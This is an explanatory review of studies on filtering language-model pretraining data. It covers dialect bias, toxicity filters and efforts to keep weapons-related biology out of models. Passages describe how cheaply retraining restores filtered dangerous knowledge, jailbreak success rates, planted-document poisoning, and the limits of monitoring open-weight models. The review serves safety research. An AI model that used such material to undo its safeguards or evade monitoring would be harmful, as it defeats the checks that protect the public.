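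A model's difficulty with a dialect doesn't prove that a filter caused it, either. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared how models handle the same text written in standard American English and in a dialect. Models treated the two versions unequally at every stage, starting with how they split words into tokens. During pretraining, the two versions pushed a model's parameters in directions that differed more than those from two unrelated texts in standard English. Restoring deleted dialect text might therefore narrow the gap without closing it.

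### When removal may help the group

A filter that removes a lot of text about a group may be removing text that abuses the group. Keeping this text would raise the group's share of the corpus, but it could also teach the model to insult people in the group.

The best evidence on this question comes from Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, in which classifiers had marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences clearly lowered the models' combined score on two stereotype benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and slightly reduced their language ability. Removing the same number of harmless sentences instead reduced language ability just as much, but did not lower the stereotype score as much.

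This control, which the DeepMind experiment lacked, provides good evidence that models learn stereotypes from toxic text itself. But the models were tiny and of an older type, related to BERT, which learns to fill in missing words. Trhlik and colleagues recommend confirming promising results on larger models.

Human ratings in the DeepMind study are consistent with this. Raters read 100 continuations of tweets in each dialect from the original model and from the one with the strictest filter. Their average toxicity rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. The drop for African American English is a little under twice its standard error, so it is only suggestive.

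These results are consistent with the findings on loss. A filtered model can be less likely to insult Black users and also worse at understanding what they write. Stereotype scores wouldn't detect this loss of understanding, because they are based on comparisons of sentences about groups and don't measure how well a model handles a group's own language.

### Separating lost abuse from lost ordinary speech

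A better test would use labels that don't come from the filter. Welbl and colleagues reported loss separately for documents with low and high toxicity scores, but they took those scores from Perspective, the same classifier they used to filter the training data. A harmless document that Perspective wrongly scored as toxic would count as toxic in both the filtering and the evaluation.

Such mistakes become more prominent after filtering. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the original model to 30.2% for the model with the strictest filter. One of the researchers checked 50 of these continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% wrongly flagged and 34% unclear.

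People, including members of the groups concerned, could instead sort a set of unseen texts into abuse and ordinary speech. The questions about harm that Stranisci and colleagues put to their two students would suit this task. Researchers could then train one model on filtered text and another on a corpus from which they had deleted the same amount at random, repeating both with several seeds. For ordinary speech by or about a group, the measure would be

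extra loss = (*L*filtered − *L*random) for the group − (*L*filtered − *L*random) for a comparison group.

Suppose one model is trained on filtered text and another on a corpus with the same amount of text deleted at random. If the filtered model has higher loss on abusive text but about the same loss on ordinary speech, the filter has mainly removed the model's familiarity with abuse. If its loss on ordinary speech is also well above the other model's, it has become less familiar with ordinary speech too. Comparing against random deletion separates the filter's effect from the effect of a smaller corpus.

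Researchers who measure only loss could still miss a serious problem. Welbl and colleagues proved this for systems that filter a model's output. If such a system accepts every text with probability at least ε, the loss on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/*n* per token. Suppose it accepts text about female actors only once in 100 million times and accepts all other text. The loss on a 100-token text about them would rise by at most about 0.18 per token, yet the system would almost never produce one. Researchers would also need to count how often a model writes about each group and have people judge the results.

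### Whether later training can restore what was lost

OpenAI's experience with images suggests that a developer can repair some of the damage after pretraining by training further on reweighted data. Text can be reweighted in the same way. If a filter removed 40% of one group's documents and 10% of everyone else's, giving the group's remaining documents about 1.5 times the weight of the others would restore the group's original share of the corpus. Text in a dialect that the filter removed at a higher rate would need a higher weight, and reweighting can't restore a fact or phrase that the filter removed entirely.

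Adding new text is another option. Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which enlarged their corpus by about 59%. This lowered stereotype scores much more than duplicating random sentences did. Swapping genders corrects an imbalance between men and women, but it offers no obvious way to replace missing text in a dialect.

Ordinary post-training may do little to reduce stereotyping. Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly three small models preferred stereotyped sentences before and after post-training. The preference fell by 2% to 4% for race, but for occupations it rose in two models and fell in the third. They conclude that developers need to address bias during pretraining. That goes further than their evidence, because they didn't test post-training designed to reduce these preferences or to teach a dialect. A more direct experiment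 would be to take a model trained on toxicity-filtered text, train it further on ordinary writing in the affected dialect, and measure how much of the lost ability returns.

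## Does filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Later training can restore some of what a filter removes. This helps if the filter removed a dialect by mistake, but an attacker can also use such training to restore some of the weapons knowledge that was filtered out.

Most safeguards against dangerous answers, such as refusal training and guardrails, come after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that these safeguards are fragile and could work only where people use the model through an interface its developer monitors. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without such monitoring. Filtering is attractive for these models because a model can't reveal what it never learned.

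Since 2025, several teams have tested filtering by training models with and without text on a dangerous subject or a harmless stand-in. The filtered models had less knowledge of the subject and usually performed about as well on everything else. But they could still use information supplied in the prompt, and anyone with the right data could restore the missing knowledge with little further training.

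### Anthropic's weapons filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic on filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data with harmful documents removed by a classifier. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models learned from the same number of examples. A difference between the models therefore can't be due to one having less text, as it could in the DeepMind experiment on toxicity.

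They tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects related to weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Anthropic calls the result a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above guessing:

reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8/8.7 ≈ 33%.

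Subtracting 25 makes sense because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so small errors in the scores change the percentage a lot. If the margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. The unfiltered model also knew little about the subject, so the experiment can't show how well filtering works on a model that would otherwise know a lot.

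Scores for prose, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filter thresholds and falling at others. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers suggests that a filter's score on synthetic documents may not predict how well it works on real ones. They had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmless and harmful ones. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, did best with 0.96, and a much smaller trained classifier got 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the small one. The model trained on data filtered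 this way scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and they used the small classifier alone.

### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a larger test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of them.

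The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on sensitive topics. Documents with at least two of these terms go to a classifier, which determines whether to remove them. Most documents never reach the classifier, so building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

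The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On a test set, the blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably even higher in the real corpus. When O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, because nearly nine in ten of the flagged documents scored below the threshold.

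The models got these scores:

| Test | No filter | Blocklist only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Weapons-related, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

Here the two-stage filter's threshold was far below 0.5, so it removed more text. In the hidden-options test, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each of four answers without showing it the other options. Both filters reduced the score on this test to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, Anthropic's formula gives a reduction of about 42% for the blocklist. The two-stage filter's higher general average comes mostly from one reading test, so it may be due to chance.

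O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored badly because they had seen fewer exam questions rather than because they knew less biology. The researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on text about the sensitive topics. Their longest test lasted 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the model's parameters), or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated text, as a company might do for its own purposes, didn't bring the knowledge back. They concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands.

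The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the weapons-related tests. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough from the fake documents about how biology papers sound to make better guesses.

### Removing medicine word by word

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether a finer filter could remove a subject with less damage to a model's knowledge of related subjects. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to make the models bad at it while keeping them good at biology.

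They compared document filtering with two kinds of token filtering. In the first, the model read medical words but wasn't trained to predict them. The second also replaced those words with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

About 77% of the documents contained medical words. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Deleting whole documents therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical passages elsewhere in the corpus. A model can learn from such passages, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English documents.

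Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than those trained with document filtering. In the largest models, both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

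### What a "7,000 times" slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect on medicine as a slowdown in computing terms. They trained a filtered model with a certain amount of computing power, *C*, and measured its loss on medical papers. They then estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, using the rule that loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−α). The slowdown is

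computing power of the filtered model / computing power of an unfiltered model with the same loss.

The largest models trained with the stronger kind of token filtering predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. This doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing power to put the knowledge back.

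The slowdowns are so large partly because loss falls very slowly as computing power rises. If α were 0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 19% higher.

The exact figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so computing power grew roughly with the square of model size. Their smallest model would therefore have used about 1/900 of the computing power of their largest. An unfiltered model using 1/7,000 would be smaller than any they trained, so the estimate depends on extending the trend beyond the data, which the 30-fold figure doesn't require.

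Loss also overstates how well token filtering works, because the filtering stops the model from learning to predict the same words the researchers then test it on. Written answers are a fairer test. Rathi and Radford asked the largest models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. The token-filtered models scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered one. When asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

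The slowdown grew with model size under every kind of filtering. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training instead of at the start.

### Protein models and an 80-dollar recovery

The least encouraging result for filtering comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn to fill in missing letters, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release their weights openly, and some already leave viral data out of training as a precaution.

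Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on either all the available proteins or a dataset without certain viral ones. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, and their narrowest removed 0.11%.

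Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their loss on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, as it had for medicine. Maiwald and colleagues also measured how well the models' rankings of mutations correlated with laboratory results, with 1 being a perfect match. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when they removed all viral proteins from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

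The damage was uneven, however. One family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's increase in loss on viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

They then retrained the filtered models on the removed viral proteins. This restored almost all of the lost ability, and the computing for the largest model cost between 47 and 79 US dollars.

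### Why the two retraining results look so different

"Resists 10,000 steps" sounds much stronger than "costs 80 dollars to undo", but the amounts of computing are similar. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For O'Brien and colleagues' longest retraining test, this is

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹.

The largest protein model needed between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ to recover fully. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the language-model test would cost about $50 at current prices. The two teams reached different conclusions mainly because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with weaker safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with what an attacker could afford.

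The retraining data differed much more. Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on the proteins the filter had removed, most of which are in public databases. O'Brien and colleagues restored only a tiny part of what filtering had removed from their language models' training data. They retrained on 24,453 research papers, while their blocklist had removed about 35 million of the corpus's 410 million documents. Even the version of their filter that removed only 0.94% of the documents took out nearly 4 million.

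The tests also differed in how closely they matched the training. The protein models were trained to fill in viral sequences and tested on the same task, while the language models were trained on scientific papers and tested with exam questions.

A filter's durability therefore depends heavily on how hard the removed data is to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and their accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think good retraining data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested. If it is right, filtering would deter many amateurs but not a well-funded group. If the data is free to download, filtering an open-weight model offers little protection. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the most dangerous data. One of their results supports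 this, since their models became good at a family of viruses only after training on examples from that family.

The studies also report different results for larger models, but these may be compatible. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining to recover, both in total and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that the share fell, but they trained their larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every size. The share can fall even if the amount of retraining rises, as long as the original training grows faster.

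### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested filtered models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

This weakness matters more now that assistants routinely search the web, because a model may be able to look up dangerous information that the filter kept it from learning. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model then adds little, since the user could have done the same search. That argument is persuasive when the user needs a simple fact, but less so when the user needs help understanding a technical paper.

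The experiment doesn't show how much a filtered model could help with such a paper. The researchers wanted questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, so a good score shows only that the model can find an answer in a short passage. Combining several difficult papers into a workable plan takes background knowledge that a filtered model may lack.

Other safeguards can cover part of this gap. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It made the models worse at using the supplied passages, and combining it with filtering generally worked better than either method alone, but no combination withstood every attack they tried. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a monitoring system more to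 detect. Monitoring helps only when the developer can observe how the model is being used.

### How much the tests can prove

Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the biology part of WMDP, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The multiple-choice results in the earlier table exclude those 405 questions.

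The unfiltered model scored 73% on the 405 easily guessed questions and 43% on the rest. The model trained with the blocklist alone scored 49% and 35%. Filtering seemed to lower accuracy by about 13 points on the full test, but by only about 8.5 points on the questions that were harder to guess. A researcher using the full test would have overestimated both what the unfiltered model knew and how much the filter removed.

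Even a test without shortcuts would measure only factual knowledge. Making a weapon also takes practical skill, equipment and planning, and none of these experiments tested whether filtering makes a person less able to make one. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measures and add that no benchmark yet links a protein model's scores to biological risk.

The models were also far smaller than those people now use. The largest of them whose size is public had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, while OpenAI's EU AI Act form for GPT-6 Astra lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The trend with size is encouraging so far. Maiwald and colleagues cite, besides their own result and Rathi and Radford's, a 2026 paper by Roland and colleagues that found filtering had a larger effect in larger language models, up to 5 billion parameters.

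The trend could reverse, though. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt. Souly and colleagues found that a roughly fixed number of planted documents can compromise a model of any size. This adds to the worry, although a model may not learn science in the same way it learns from documents designed to change its behaviour.

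### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of classification mistakes by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels before filtering. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and further increases did less additional damage. Their best classifier disagreed with about 11% of the reference labels, which were themselves imperfect.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. This removes nearly all of the medical text and a good deal of other text, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that this worked in models of up to 521 million parameters, though the models performed worse on every subject.

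Gradient routing instead keeps the dangerous text in the training data and controls where the model stores what it learns from it. During training, each example produces a *gradient*, which specifies how much to adjust each parameter. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed blocking parts of the gradient so that chosen examples change only chosen parameters. After training, developers can delete those parameters, which should remove the dangerous knowledge.

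Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that reserves a small part of the model for the dangerous subject and sorts text into three groups:

- Text labelled dangerous changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text confidently labelled safe trains the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label can change any parameter.

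When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Gradient routing tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved parameters already handle the subject, so an unlabelled document on it mostly changes those parameters. When the developer deletes them, the model loses much of what it learned from the document.

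Shilov and colleagues first compared gradient routing with filtering by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, gradient routing removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering, but it also made the model somewhat worse at English. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

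They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared their method, gradient routing, with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, gradient routing left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but it needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

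But gradient routing doesn't seem to resist retraining any better than filtering does. The model trained with it took 92 million tokens of biology text to recover, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for the strict one. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. Gradient routing's advantage over filtering is therefore that it copes better with bad labels, and so far the evidence comes only from very small models.

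### What medicine, defence and teaching would lose

The facts that could help someone misuse a virus overlap with the facts doctors, vaccine researchers and biology teachers need. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", and the strict filter deletes any page with two terms from the list. Some topics in the weapons-related test are also legitimate research fields, such as viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy.

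A filtered model can keep stable scores on general tests and still get seriously worse at biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues left four biology and medical topics out of their main test of general knowledge. They tested school and college biology separately, but not virology or medical genetics, because these overlapped too much with the weapons-related questions. If filtering made a model worse at answering a medical student's question about a virus, that loss would therefore either count as a success for the filter or go unmeasured. The same problem affects people who work on biological defence, who need to understand the threats they are trying to detect and treat.

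A filtered model may also give false answers instead of stating that it lacks the information, as in the botulism example. A patient who believed such an answer could be harmed. Training the model to refuse medical questions might prevent that harm, but the patient would still have no answer.

Filtering makes a model slightly less useful on average, but the loss falls mostly on people in a few professions. Developers can reduce this loss by filtering more precisely. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter lowered the weapons-related scores almost as much as the blocklist alone and kept general scores higher, with very little extra computing. On this evidence, developers have little reason to delete everything the blocklist flags.

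Developers can also offer different versions of a model to different people. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, which a developer could make with fairly little compute by training the filtered model on the removed text. Gradient routing could produce both versions in a single training run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a restricted database, where its ability to use supplied information would be an advantage.

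These arrangements require a developer who controls access, so they don't work for a model that anyone can download. But filtering also hinders science less when the missing ability is cheap to restore, which is the same reason it is a weak safeguard for open-weight protein models. A vaccine laboratory with the right data could restore the ability for the same 80 dollars.

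## Can a model that saw little harmful text still recognise it?

Filtering may also weaken a model's useful ability to recognise harmful text. A forum may use a language model to find abusive posts, and a chatbot has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse it. Filtering removes examples that could help the model learn to do both.

In experiments, models trained on less toxic text were worse at detecting it, but models trained without medical text could still tell medical text from other text. These results may be compatible, because recognising a subject is a different task from recognising that someone is using ordinary words to abuse or deceive.

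### Less toxic output, but weaker detection

The main toxicity experiment, from 2023, used models with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Longpre and colleagues trained one model on C4 without the blocklist and five more on the versions filtered at their five Perspective thresholds. They then trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new examples.

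The researchers used four tests from three collections. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, ToxiGen contains machine-written text about minority groups that is often subtly hostile, and DynaHate, which supplied two rounds as separate tests, contains hate speech meant to fool classifiers. A model's score on each test is the percentage chance that it ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50.

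Separately, they measured how often each model produced toxic text itself. The table shows average changes compared with the model trained on all of C4:

| Delete pages scoring above | Change in toxicity detection | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| 0.7 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| 0.5 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| 0.3 | −5.2% | −52.1% |

At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and detection by less than 2%, a tradeoff many developers would accept. The strictest filter halved toxic output, but detection fell almost three times as much as at 0.5. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, where the score on the last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. This means the model ranked a pair of texts wrongly about 24% of the time instead of 16%. On ToxiGen the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

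C4's original blocklist weakened detection by 1.8%, the same as filtering with Perspective at the 0.5 threshold, but it reduced toxic output less, by 26%.

Longpre and colleagues didn't train a model on a random sample of C4 of the same size, so some of the loss might come from having less text. Two of their other results suggest this isn't the main reason. When they deleted the least toxic 8% of C4 instead, detection improved on all four tests, by 1.4% on average, and toxic output rose by 16%. A quality filter that deleted more than half of C4 also improved detection.

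Chance is harder to rule out, because they trained only one model for each setting. They also report two Social Bias Frames scores for unfiltered C4, 91.2 in one set of results and 93.1 in another. That gap is larger than the effect of any of the five thresholds on the same test. But the two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 have almost the same average over the four tests, and detection got steadily worse as the filter got stricter. The same happened on the Pile, where the strictest filter lowered detection by 2.7%. So there is good evidence that filtering makes detection worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

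Some sources mattered more for detection than their size would suggest. Leaving out the Pile's books, 7% of its text, lowered detection by 1.3%. Leaving out web pages that Reddit users had recommended, another 7%, lowered it by 1.5%. A toxicity filter lowered detection by about as much only when it removed 19% of the Pile. Books and web pages also had the most text that scored as toxic.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to pretrain models in a way that preserves their ability to detect toxicity, and to reduce their toxic output afterwards by other means. For models that will work mainly with toxic text, they recommend deleting some of the least toxic pages so that the toxic ones make up a larger share of the corpus.

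### Quality filters and detection

The paper is inconsistent about how quality filters affect toxicity detection. The caption to the detailed results describes a decrease, while the main text reports an improvement of about 2%. The scores support the main text. From the mildest quality filter to the strictest, detection changed by −0.1%, +1.1%, +1.2% and +1.8%.

Toxic output also rose, by between 7% and 11%. One likely reason is that quality filters can concentrate toxic text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the highest-quality pages instead also raised toxic output by about 10%. That deletion lowered detection by 0.9%, so a model may need well-written text as well as toxic text to become good at detection.

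### Why a rare concept may be hard to isolate

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed a reason why removing toxic text could make toxicity harder to control. Researchers often find that a concept, or *feature*, corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A model has more features to represent than its activations have dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap, or *entanglement*, of a feature *i* as

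the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length one. The result is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

They tested how overlap depends on the amount of data by training tiny models on artificial sequences. Three generators each produced four patterns from the same four symbols, which made twelve patterns, but the models' activations had only four dimensions. Twelve directions can't all be at right angles in four dimensions. Even in the best possible arrangement, some pair has to overlap by at least

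√((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43.

Li and colleagues then made one generator's patterns rarer than the rest and trained ten models at each level of rarity. The rare patterns overlapped more with other patterns than the common ones did. As the researchers added more of the rare data, this overlap fell sharply towards about 0.8, the average for the common patterns.

If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on a filtered corpus would represent it along a direction it also uses for unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity would disturb those concepts too. But toxicity is much vaguer than a sequence of four symbols, and a language model has far more than four dimensions, so the idea needed a test on real text.

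### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

For that test, Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of clean text from C4 the same. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

The models got better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text grew. The researchers tested this by putting four examples in the prompt and asking for a yes or no answer about each ToxiGen text, without training the models on labelled examples. General ability hardly changed, and every version averaged 51% or 52% across eight standard tests.

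The researchers also examined the models with *probes*, simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations to test what those activations distinguish. They fitted one to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In the model trained with 25% 4chan text, the average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than in the model trained on C4 alone, but more heads had especially accurate probes. The number of such heads matters because the researchers' method for reducing toxicity uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

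The probes support the claim that these models distinguish toxic text better, but they are only indirect evidence about why. Unlike the toy experiment, they don't measure overlap, and a probe could detect toxicity accurately even along a direction that the model also uses for something else.

### Steering the models away from toxicity

Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, or *steering*. They chose 30 attention heads and, while the model was writing, shifted those heads' activations in the direction of harmless text at one of three strengths. They then used Perspective to score the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to check whether steering had damaged the models' language.

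| 4chan share and steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0%, weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0%, medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0%, strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10%, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

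Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. With weak steering, the 4chan model was the less toxic of the two. This steering lowered its ToxiGen score by 33 points and the other model's by 5, and raised each model's loss by only 0.03.

Strong steering did much more damage. It raised the 10% model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which multiplied its perplexity by about 1.8, compared with about 1.3 for the clean model at the same setting. The score of 2.63 may partly be due to the model becoming worse at writing anything.

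Comparing the two models at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 10% model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. But on RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model had little advantage. It scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, while the clean model with strong steering scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. The results may differ because ToxiGen's prompts are about minority groups, whom users of that 4chan board often targeted.

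The researchers also gave the models a written instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content. This lowered the 10% model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.08 to 24.84, with no change in loss, but the clean model's score barely changed, from 31.15 to 31.00.

Adding still more 4chan text didn't help. Above 10%, toxicity under steering began to rise again, although it stayed below the clean model's.

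### Fine-tuning and preference training

Few developers steer their models' activations this way, so results for ordinary post-training are more useful. Li and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer the better of two answers.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
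|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

4chan text made little difference with supervised fine-tuning but a large difference with DPO. After DPO, the 10% model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. This is better evidence for Li and colleagues' argument than the steering results, because the clean model reached a similar score only with strong steering and a much higher loss.

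They also attacked the models with automatically generated strings of text designed to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 10% model. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5% respectively. With 200 prompts, the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering. Filters remove a mixture of abuse, sexual health pages, court records and much else, whereas this experiment added only 4chan text. The smallest amount it added was 5% of the corpus, while Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. Leaving ordinary toxic web text in the corpus might therefore have a much smaller effect, good or bad.

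The approach also leaves more toxicity in the pretrained model and relies on later steps to suppress it. That may suit a company that controls how people use its model, but not the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone could run without steering.

### Recognising medicine without having learned it

Rathi and Radford expected a similar problem with their medical filters, because a model might need to know some medicine to notice that a question is medical and refuse it. They tested for this in two ways and did not find the problem with token filtering in either test.

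Probes fitted to tell medical tokens from other tokens worked only slightly less well on models trained with filtered data than on unfiltered models, and the gap closed as the models got larger. The largest filtered models had learned so little medicine that they scored near chance on medical exams, yet their activations still differed between medical tokens and other tokens.

The second test was closer to how developers use models. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions with a single sentence while answering ordinary requests normally. They repeated this training with three random seeds. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals.

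The result depended on how they had filtered the pretraining data:

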